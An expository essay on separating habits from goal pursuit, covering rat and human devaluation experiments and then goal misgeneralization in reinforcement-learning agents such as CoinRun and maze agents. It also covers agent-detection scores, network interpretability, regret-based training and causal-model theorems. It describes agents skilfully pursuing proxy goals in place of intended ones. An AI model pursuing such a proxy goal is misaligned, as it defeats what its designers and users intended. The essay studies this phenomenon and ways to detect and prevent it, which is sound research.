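Wild rats don't press levers for food, so a laboratory rat that does must have learned it in training. There are two old accounts of what it learns. According to the first, which goes back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, food that follows a press strengthens a link between the rat's surroundings and the act of pressing, but the food is not part of what the rat learns. This link is a learned script, and psychologists call the behavior it controls a *habit*. According to the second account, the rat learns that pressing brings food, and it presses because it wants the food. As long as the rat is hungry and the lever works, both accounts predict that it will press.

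Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson separated scripted behavior from goal pursuit in 1981 with a procedure now called *outcome devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free, whatever they did. Then, away from the lever, they made some rats ill after they ate the food they had worked for, and others ill after they ate the free food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food. The rats that had fallen ill from the food they had worked for pressed significantly less than the others.

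The experimenters had to make the rats ill away from the lever. If the rats had become ill while pressing, the illness might have weakened the link between the box and the press, and even a pure habit could have declined. Because nothing bad had ever followed a press, a rat with only a habit should have pressed as before.

The second food rules out simpler explanations. All the rats had been ill and had learned to dislike one of the foods. If illness had merely dulled their appetite or made them sluggish, both groups would have pressed less. The two groups differed only in whether the food they had learned to dislike was the one they had earned by pressing.

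Withholding the food during the test is less obvious, and it matters most. If the lever still delivered pellets, a rat with only a habit would press, taste a disgusting pellet and become a little less inclined to press again. After several pellets it would behave just like a rat that had foreseen the result. When the lever delivers nothing, the rat cannot learn from the test that pressing now leads to disgusting food. To press less than the others, it has to combine two things it learned on separate occasions, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad. The rats do learn during the test that the lever no longer delivers food, so pressing declines in both groups. Experimenters therefore keep the test short and compare the groups with each other.

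De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, write that an animal must know that its action produces the outcome, and must be able to judge the outcome by its present needs and act on that judgment. An animal that fails the test may lack either ability for mundane reasons. Dickinson and Bernard Balleine argued that rats learn about changes in a food's value largely by eating it. A rat that has been ill but has not tasted the pellets since may keep pressing because it does not yet know that it dislikes them, like the tic-tac-toe player whom nobody told about the reversed rule.

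Many experimenters now let the animal eat its fill instead of making it ill. But hunger can act as a cue, and a script could contain the instruction "press when hungry". *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* (2022), a study of how rats learn sequences of actions, shows the usual remedy. The experimenters tested each rat once when it was full of the sucrose pellets it had worked for and once when it was full of grain pellets. The rat was full both times, so a difference in pressing has to come from the value of the particular food.

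### Long training and habits that are hard to produce

In 1982 Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses with rats that had made 500. After their food had lost its value, the rats with 100 presses pressed less, but the rats with 500 pressed as much as rats whose food was still good. With more training, the same action had apparently turned from goal pursuit into a script, and nothing in the rats' behavior before the test would have revealed the change. A rat that passed the test after 100 rewards might therefore fail it after 500.

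Dickinson suspected that well-trained rats become insensitive to devaluation because they no longer experience the connection between pressing more and eating more, not because of practice itself. They press so steadily that they hardly ever find out what happens when they don't press. This would explain why Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found that rats trained on two actions, each earning a different food, were still sensitive to devaluation after long training. These rats could choose between the actions, and went without one food whenever they worked for the other.

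Other researchers have also had trouble producing habits by long training alone. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a 2019 review, notes that many studies found no habit even after extensive training. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats that had pressed for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less after drinking some beforehand. The rats in the sequence study, half of which trained twice a day, practiced a series of five responses and also showed no sign of habit.

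In people the effect has been even harder to find. Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues ran five experiments that compared shorter with longer training:

| Task | People | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
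| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Some coins now cost points |
| Press a key to win snacks (New York) | 64 | 1 or 3 days, on average 1,897 or 8,642 presses | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| Press a key to win snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 1 or 3 days, on average 2,105 or 11,407 presses | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more |

In all five experiments, participants cut back on responses that no longer benefited them, and longer training did not reliably change this. In the shock experiment, they responded 74 percent less to the signal for the disconnected wrist and 2 percent less to the other signal. The noise experiment gave a hint of an effect (p = 0.062), but the people with the most training were, if anything, more flexible than those with half as much. The snack experiments copied a 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and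 colleagues, until then the only one to show that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation.

De Wit and colleagues admit that even longer training might have worked, citing a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit. Their participants may also have formed habits but overridden them, since they knew what the task was and had time to think. Some evidence for this comes from experiments in which people make the old, trained response when forced to respond very quickly, but respond correctly when given more time. A person can evidently have a script and a goal at once, and the time available helps determine which one controls the response.

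Continued pressing is ambiguous as well. Two other teams repeated the snack experiment and also found no effect of longer training, but most of their participants kept pressing for the snack they had just eaten, even after one day of training. Both teams concluded that the task produces habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that the snack had not lost its value. Participants knew they would not have to eat the snacks they won, so they could save them for later. They may also have pressed because they were bored.

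To check, they replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth money, and after training told participants that one of the two would now cost them money. The 107 students in the analysis had completed either two blocks of training on one day or twelve blocks over three days, and the amount of training again made no difference. This time most of them behaved as someone pursuing money would. Habit-like pressing was more common among those whose ratings suggested that they had missed or misunderstood the announcement. Data from the two earlier teams similarly showed more of it where the devaluation had worked less well. The correlation is not conclusive, since an inattentive person might both miss the announcement and press out of routine, but it is a good reason to doubt that most of the persistent pressers had formed a habit. A person who still wants the snack and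 presses for it is pursuing a goal, even if the experimenter thinks the snack has become worthless.

Long training has produced habits in people at least once. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) describes a phone game that people played in their daily lives. Longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. Oddly, the most engaged players, who had practiced more and won more, were more likely to remain goal-directed. The amount of practice is evidently a poor guide to whether an action has become a habit, so a tester has to run a devaluation test to find out.

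### When the action stops producing the food

A companion test, *contingency degradation*, leaves the food as attractive as ever and changes whether the action produces it. The usual measure of how much an action helps is

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press).

If pressing the lever produces food 60 percent of the time and waiting never does, ΔP is 0.6. An experimenter can lower ΔP to zero by also giving food 60 percent of the time when the rat does not press. A rat that presses in order to get food then has no reason to continue, whereas a habit should persist for some time, because food still follows 60 percent of presses.

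Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, made ΔP negative. Their participants saw a geometric figure on a screen and could press a key once a second to win coins. During training, a press was rewarded 60 percent of the time and waiting earned nothing. In the test, the reward rate for pressing stayed at 60 percent, but waiting was now rewarded 90 percent of the time, for a ΔP of −0.3. Over a two-minute block, pressing every second would earn 72 rewards on average, compared with 108 for never pressing.

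In the first experiment, 50 students trained with one figure for 24 blocks and with another for only 6. When the rule changed, the share of available seconds in which they pressed fell from 90 to 38 percent for the first figure and from 88 to 36 percent for the second. The extra training made no difference, and two further experiments also showed no effect.

This test is harder to interpret than devaluation because participants have to discover the change during the test. A person who presses every second will never find out what happens when they wait. They will keep pressing and fail the test even though they are still pursuing the goal. After the change, the students' estimates of whether pressing helped varied widely. Given enough time, a learner that only strengthens whatever response came before a reward could also pass, because waiting is now rewarded more often. The two tests also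 seem to measure partly different abilities. Molinero and colleagues cite experiments in which damage to particular brain structures left rats sensitive to devaluation but not to changes in contingency.

### Mazes, shortcuts and an unchanged lever

The idea of changing an outcome's value predates the lever experiments. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end and soon made few errors. Another never found any and improved only a little. A third group first found food on the eleventh day, and the next day these rats made about as few errors as those that had always been fed. They had apparently learned the layout before there was any food, and used that knowledge once there was. Tolman called this *latent learning*. It was hard to reconcile with the view that animals learn only when their responses are rewarded, and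 a long controversy followed. Most later experiments found the effect, though a substantial minority did not, and some critics suggested that leaving the maze had been a small reward.

In the latent learning experiment the maze looked the same on the twelfth day as on the tenth. In the devaluation experiment the lever, the box and the rat's training were all unchanged. This is what makes such tests more informative than merely putting an animal somewhere strange. A habit depends on the stimulus, so if the stimulus stays the same the habit predicts the same behavior. A goal-directed animal that knows about the change should behave differently. The two hypotheses therefore make opposite predictions about one and the same lever. (Some theorists go further and define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different consequences.)

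A strange situation often doesn't separate the hypotheses so well. A rat that wants food may freeze in an unfamiliar box or fail to recognize the lever, and a rat with only a habit may press the right lever because it resembles the old one. The shortcut experiment that Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish published in 1946 shows the second problem. They trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked it and offered eighteen new paths fanning out in different directions. The largest group, 36 percent of the rats, took a path that led almost exactly to where the food had been. Tolman concluded that the rats had something like a map, but a lamp had stood near the food throughout, and a rat that had merely learned to run toward the light would have picked much the same path. Later experimenters mostly failed to replicate the result, especially when they removed such landmarks.

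## Game-playing agents whose goal object was moved

AI researchers have deliberately designed video games with the kind of ambiguity that the lamp created in Tolman's shortcut experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents in games where the rewarded object always came with another feature, such as a place or a color, and then separated the two. Because the researchers controlled how the computer generated the training levels, they knew the agents had never seen the new arrangement, whereas nobody could know whether the situations Fabre's wasps faced were new to them.

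They used reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a game many times and an algorithm adjusts it so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The program was a neural network that received the pixels on the screen and chose a button to press.

### A coin that was no longer at the end

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right end next to a wall. They then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

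This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. "Go right" was a *proxy goal*, one that coincides with the intended goal in training but can differ from it elsewhere. In a *capability failure*, by contrast, the skills do not carry over. An agent that had memorized a sequence of button presses would fail this way, running into the first enemy that was not where it had been in training. Training on so many levels makes memorized sequences useless, and a list like Block's, with an entry for every possible screen, would be far too large.

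Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Moving the coin in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the number of missed coins, and larger shares reduced it further. The same kind of network could therefore learn to go for the coin, but the original agents had never trained on a level where that differed from going to the end.

An agent can also pick up a coin by accident if the coin lies in its path. To measure this, Langosco and colleagues tested how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even the agents that had only seen coins at the end of the level got the visible coin slightly more often than that, so seeing it may have influenced them slightly.

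Agents very often collect the coin by accident in *CoinRun*. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained agent with a script that ignores the screen and switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. The script collected the coin in 55.5 percent of levels and the trained agent in 59.1 percent. An agent retrained with the aim of making it seek the coin reached 71.7 percent. If the retrained agent represents a system with the goal, the ratio P(pass | goal) / P(pass | script) is only about 1.3, so a single collected coin is almost no evidence that the agent was pursuing it. Behavior in individual levels can be much stronger evidence. In one level, the agent without the extra training kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it, while the retrained agent turned back and took the coin.

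### Corners, colors and keys

Langosco and colleagues found similar behavior in a maze where a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese at random places within a region around the corner, so that going to the corner did not always reach it. The agents did better as the region grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

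In another maze task, the reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random place, so no location could serve as a proxy. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent went for the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). "Reach the line" and "reach the yellow thing" had earned the same reward in training. Langosco and colleagues point out that choosing the gem is a failure only if the designer meant the agent to reach the line.

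In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied over 1,000 agents and concluded that these agents' apparent preference for yellow depended largely on which color channel each one happened to use. A screen produces yellow by combining its red and green channels, and an agent can detect a yellow line through either one. An agent that relies on the red channel cannot see a pure green line on a black background. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one in a simplified maze, many agents preferred the line to the yellow gem, while others still preferred the gem. The agents' training differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels.

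The channel was only a partial explanation, since an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for about half of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. One agent's test results may therefore be a poor guide to how another will behave, even if both were trained the same way.

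The last of these games involves keys and chests. Opening a chest takes one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting another key always helped. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the corner of the screen where the keys it already had were displayed. Keys were a means to the reward, but the agent treated them as if they were valuable in themselves. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also includes useless keys, in a grid that a language model had to cross.

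### A wall that agents could pass through

Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agents were not pursuing it, but several other goals still fit their behavior. They might have been trying to move right, or to reach the wall that the coin had always been next to. Both goals take an agent to the same place, so Langosco and colleagues let agents pass through the wall. An agent trying to reach the wall should stop there or come back to it. Every time an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right (n = 114).

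In this type of reinforcement learning, one part of the network, the *actor*, chooses the actions, and another, the *critic*, estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. Anyone who used the critic's estimate to infer the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would stay at the wall.

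*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the learned goal in CoinRun as "go to the end of the level". That description fits the experiment with the moved coin, but if "the end of the level" means the wall, the result of the trial with a permeable wall is evidence against it. Testers can only design such a trial for goals they have thought of.

### Agent or device?

Langosco and colleagues wanted to define goal misgeneralization without relying on anyone's impression that an agent was pursuing a goal, so they adapted a score from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). That paper starts from Dennett's idea that an observer can describe a system either by its mechanism or by its goals. It defines a *device* as a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs and an *agent* as a system described by what it optimizes.

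Suppose an observer records a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions in one trial. The observer asks how probable that trajectory is for each device d on a list, weights the answers by how plausible each device was beforehand, and adds them up. The same calculation for each reward function R gives the probability under the agent description:

p_dev(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) w(d)

p_agt(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) w(R)

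If the observer initially considers agents and devices equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

Langosco and colleagues say that a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average, p_agt is larger than p_dev. They checked this on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with walls. Each possible goal was to reach one particular square. An agent with that goal takes a best step toward it with probability 1 − ε and some other step with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε. The routes did not come from trained networks. The experimenters generated them by rule to imitate different kinds of success and failure:

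| Route | How the experimenters generated it | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Misdirected | Shortest path to the usual place, though the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Memorized | Random steps, then the known route if the path crosses it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

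A smaller number in the middle columns means a better explanation. For the misdirected route, the difference is 30 − 14.1 = 15.9. With natural logarithms, the route is therefore e^15.9, or about eight million, times as probable under the agent description as under the device description, which puts the posterior closer to 1 than the printed 0.9999. For the memorized route, the difference is 3 in favor of the device description, which gives odds of about 1 to 20 for the agent description and a posterior of 0.047, not the published 0.0674. The printed logarithms are rounded, and a difference of about 2.6 would give the published figure.

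The misdirected and robust routes therefore get similar scores, while the memorized route gets a different one. Only the reward shows that the misdirected route leads to the wrong place.

### What the score takes for granted

The result depends on which devices and goals the observer lists and how the observer weights them. The devices on the grid respond only to the kind of square directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty square, while the agents take account of their position. A table that lists a move for every position would reproduce the misdirected route perfectly, but it isn't among the devices. Adding all such tables with equal weight would change the result little, because together they give each of the four moves a probability of one quarter on every square the system has not yet visited. An observer who gave extra weight to short, sensible routines could get a different result.

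Orseau and colleagues discuss the most general way to favor short descriptions, which is to consider every possible program and give shorter ones more weight. This runs into much the same difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann found with simplicity, because one of these programs can contain a planning procedure. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting each program's running time, which reduces the difficulty.

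The examples from Orseau and colleagues show how much the list of goals matters. One system on a grid turned whenever it met a wall, and it was classified as a device with near certainty. The researchers remark that one might be tempted to say it "wants to avoid walls", but the only goals on the list were to reach one of four balloons. Another system headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. If the observer assumed that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, the device description scored better (64.5 against 92.1 on the scale of the table above). If the observer allowed the goal to change, the agent description of the same behavior scored much better, at 30.3. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's assumptions and call the probability subjective.

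A high score is also weak evidence of what happens inside the system. One example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used without its search. The network only reacts to the position on the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

The calculation quickly becomes impractical outside small grids. It requires finding the best behavior for every candidate goal, which a computer can do for a few hundred squares, but nobody could list all the reward functions that might apply to the pixels of CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues mention that one could in principle train a new agent on each candidate reward and observe its behavior, but they call this intractable. Their own training runs took about 30 GPU-hours each, so even 400 candidates would take about 12,000 GPU-hours. For CoinRun, they relied on a plausible description of the goal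 and did not compute a score.

The later measure by MacDermott and colleagues avoids the long list when the observer has a particular goal in mind. As they point out, a policy that does as badly as possible at a goal can score just as high as one that does as well as possible. An agent that dodged every coin would count as highly goal-directed with respect to coins. That is reasonable if the question is whether its behavior could be an accident, but an observer could not tell from the score alone whether the agent was seeking coins or avoiding them.

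### A goal or a short script?

The CoinRun agent's behavior fits both the goal "get as far right as possible" and a short script, "press right and jump when something is in the way". The levels don't distinguish the two well, because they run from left to right. A script that never moved left still picked up more than half the coins. A better test would be a level with a dead end on the right and a way around it that starts by going left. An agent trying to get far to the right should turn back, if it can find the way, while the script would stay stuck. Langosco and colleagues do not report such a test. Their CoinRun results are therefore strong evidence that the agents were not pursuing the coin, but much weaker evidence that they were pursuing any other goal.

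The maze provides better evidence because the route to the upper right corner differs from maze to maze, so a fixed preference for moving up or right would not be enough to reach it. An agent could eventually reach the corner by following one wall, since these mazes contain no loops, but it would explore many dead ends on the way. If an agent takes a direct route through a maze it has never seen, we can predict its moves better by assuming it is heading for the corner than by assuming it follows either routine.

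The definition in Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, largely avoids this question. In their account, a system misgeneralizes its goal in a new setting if:

- it has the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal there;
- its behavior is not consistent with the intended goal; and
- its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

"Consistent with a goal" means only that an observer can see the behavior as performing some task well. Shah and colleagues do not require the system to represent the goal internally, and they accept that several goals may fit the same behavior. They look for examples in which the system scores nearly as high as possible on a non-trivial task. "Go right" can therefore count as the CoinRun agent's goal even if a script produces the behavior.

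The definition by Langosco and colleagues lacks the condition about capabilities, so an agent that could not carry out the intended task would also qualify, as long as it looked purposeful. Shah and colleagues say that a system is capable of a task if it can learn to do the task well in little time compared with learning it from scratch. Armstrong and colleagues provide some evidence that a CoinRun agent meets this condition. After 200 million training steps, they trained their agent for only 100,000 more in levels with randomly placed coins. It then collected clearly more coins than the ordinary agent, so it must already have had most of the necessary skill.

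Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that has to visit colored spheres in a particular order. In training, the agent learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully around the obstacles and was penalized repeatedly. The agent could observe the penalties, so it had the information it needed to stop following.

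In another example from Shah and colleagues, goal pursuit is harder to distinguish from scripted behavior. They gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher output "What's 6?" Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. But Gopher would also give this reply if it were continuing the pattern of the examples, and that explanation doesn't mention any outcome the model might be trying to bring about.

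An agent may not fully pursue either the intended goal or the proxy. In a simple game, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting apples and penalized it when monsters caught it. The agent could also collect shields, which protected it from the monsters. They trained it in 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, and then had it play for 200 steps. After the monsters were gone, it still collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long games, but it did collect some apples. Its behavior was between "collect shields when there are monsters" and "always collect shields".

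### Inside a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five-square region in the upper right corner. They ran the network in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere, choosing mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverged. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so "it goes to the corner" describes this network poorly.

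Using three distances in the maze, Mini and colleagues could predict whether the mouse would get the cheese with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. They conclude that the network pursues different goals in different circumstances. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese affected the mouse's choice even after they controlled for path length. This is odd for a system that is simply trying to reach cheese, since only the path matters for getting there. It suggests that the mouse follows something rather like a script with two rules, approaching cheese that is nearby on the screen and otherwise heading toward the corner.

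However, the mouse's behavior does depend on information about where the cheese is. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out roughly like the maze. Eleven of these were active at the location of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these eleven channels with activity recorded in another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent if it was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, and it ignored the real cheese.

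A memorized route would not respond to such an edit. The experiment resembles outcome devaluation because the maze on the screen stays the same and only something inside the system changes, though here the change is to the goal's apparent location rather than its value. The edits could not send the mouse to every location, and moving the real cheese worked better than editing the channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. The edits show that a location represented inside the network helps determine where the mouse goes, but not that the network plans a route by considering the consequences of its moves.

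### Which goal will training produce?

Later work has dealt more with predicting and preventing goal misgeneralization than with demonstrating it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain color and shape in a maze. Most of them learned to reach one object in the first stage of training and another in the second. Brown and Young then tested each agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects and recorded which object it reached first in 100 mazes per pair.

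The agents had never had to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young tested whether a single score s for each object could account for them, with

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, an agent should choose A over B and B over C 73 percent of the time each, and A over C 88 percent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agents chose more often in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs. The choices were largely consistent, as one would expect if the agents had stable preferences. But a simple rule such as "approach whatever looks most like the training object" would also produce consistent choices, so consistency alone does not show whether the agents were pursuing goals or following short scripts.

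The preferences also depended on the agents' training history. After the second stage of training, an agent was still attracted to features of the first object, even if the second object lacked them. Brown and Young modeled this with ten variables, one for each color and shape. They fitted the model to agents trained on a single object, and it also predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages. Shape mattered more than color in these mazes, the opposite of what the yellow gem results had suggested. Given the color channels, neither result is likely to hold for trained agents in general.

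Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, examined how much varied training is enough. Suppose that a fraction α of the training levels separates the intended goal from the proxy, and that scores range from 0 to 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy does perfectly on the remaining levels and at worst gets 0 instead of 1 on these, so its average falls short of the best possible by at most α. If training accepts any agent within ε of the best average, the proxy is good enough whenever

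α ≤ ε.

With 2 percent of such levels, an agent that ignores the intended goal loses at most 0.02 on average. That was enough to correct the CoinRun agents, but it is not enough in every game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed about 10 percent in their own versions of the corner maze and of the keys and chests. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy was "go to the dish", 1 percent was enough.

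Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to have an adversary choose training levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's actual score. An agent that runs to the corner and ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary selects more of those levels. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable will come within ε of the best score under any new mixture of the available levels. In their experiments, the strongest version worked even when only one original level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals. But it used an exact calculation of the best possible score, which is rarely available. With an estimate instead, it did worse than ordinary training on the keys-and-chests task. The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels. Testers could use the same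 search, because high-regret levels are good places to look for differences between the intended goal and a proxy nobody has thought of yet.

If no training level separates the goals, more training of the same kind cannot help. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state this formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call training *ambiguous* between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. If the goals differ greatly elsewhere, and a training method may produce any agent that performs optimally in training, then it may produce one that skillfully pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, because the agents that perform optimally in training include one that acts on the intended goal there and on the other goal everywhere else.

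The lemma does not establish how likely such an agent is. Real training methods are more likely to produce some of the agents that do well than others, and Brown and Young's results suggest that researchers can partly predict which ones will result. But those predictions came from watching many similar agents in new situations, not from their training performance.

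## What theorems allow us to infer from success in new environments

For a new kind of system, nobody has a record like the one Brown and Young had for their maze agents. A theorem can help because it applies to any system that meets its assumptions, however that system works inside. Several researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, have tried to prove what a system must be like if it succeeds under changed conditions.

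### A mouse on ice

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues took the first step in *Discovering Agents* (2022) by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions began to affect the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly stops the water perfectly, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that the agent-or-device score is based only on what a system actually does, and so might count the rock as an agent.

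Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. Now let an experimenter change the odds so that the cheese is on the right only one time in ten. The two figures change places, and a mouse that wants cheese should go left. The same happens if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice sends the mouse to the wrong side three times out of four. A smaller change would be useless as a test. With the cheese on the right 60 percent of the time, going right is still better (0.55 against 0.45), so a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse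 that always goes right behave alike.

The mouse must also be able to find out about the change, a problem that also arises in contingency degradation. Kenton and colleagues imagine many rounds in which the mouse can learn from earlier ones. If the experimenter changes the odds in every round and waits until the mouse's behavior settles, a mouse that wants cheese should adapt. If the experimenter then moves the cheese in a single round, the mouse can't know, so its failure to adapt isn't evidence that it doesn't want cheese.

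The same method can separate what an agent wants from what it uses as a means. Suppose the experimenter arranges that the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up. A mouse that only wants cheese should then stop responding to changes in the ice. If it still responds, it apparently cares about its position for some other reason. The answer depends on which variables the experimenter records, so someone who records the mouse's position but not the cheese will conclude that the position is the goal.

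By this definition, many finished systems are not agents. If someone replaces a heater with a cooling unit, the thermostat will still switch the cooling unit on when the room is cold. The thermostat together with its designers does qualify, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the policy generally stays the same once training ends. The CoinRun agents fit this description, since they ran past the moved coin until someone trained them further.

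Some finished programs do qualify, including the minimax player, as long as it receives the rules as an input. Unfortunately, the table player with a second set of entries also qualifies, because the definition requires a system to respond to changes but doesn't specify how it must compute the response.

### Doing well after an announced change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, ask what a system must know to respond well. They measure performance by regret, defined here as the gap between the best possible expected score and the system's own.

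In their setting, an agent observes some variables and makes one decision. Its score depends on the decision and on other variables, some of which it may not see. A shift changes these variables by a fixed rule, for example by setting one to a constant, adding an amount to it or swapping its two values. The experimenter may also combine several shifts and give each a probability. The agent learns which shift has occurred but gets no practice under the new conditions.

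Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent has zero regret under all such shifts, its decisions can be used to work out a complete causal model of everything that influences the score, including which variables affect which others and with what probabilities. If the regret is small but not zero, the decisions yield an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to the regret. The only exceptions are cases where finely tuned numbers happen to hide a variable's influence.

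The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. In a simplified case, an agent bets on whether a patient has a certain disease, which has probability p, and scores 1 if it is right. The experimenter announces that, with probability m, a treatment has already cured the patient. The patient is then still ill with probability (1 − m)p, and an agent with zero regret will bet on illness as long as this exceeds one half. If the agent switches its bet at m = 0.375, p must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. The experimenter can repeat the procedure twice, first announcing that all patients now have high blood pressure and then that none do. If the two values of p differ, blood pressure affects the disease.

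An agent needs more than correlations to predict the effects of an intervention. If a symptom and a disease usually occur together, the agent can predict either from the other. But to predict what happens when someone suppresses the symptom, it has to know which one causes the other. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To judge their risks well from the first day, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

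A causal model is also sufficient. Anyone who has it can calculate a good policy for every shift.

The theorem applies only to agents that do well under shifts in all the relevant variables. Moving the coin in CoinRun was only one kind of shift. Richens and Everitt expect that success under fewer shifts would still require some causal knowledge, but they did not prove it. They also assumed that the agent's decision does not affect the other variables, which is true of a forecaster but not of a robot. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. The paper also considers the harder case of an agent that must infer from its own experience which environment it is in.

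### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

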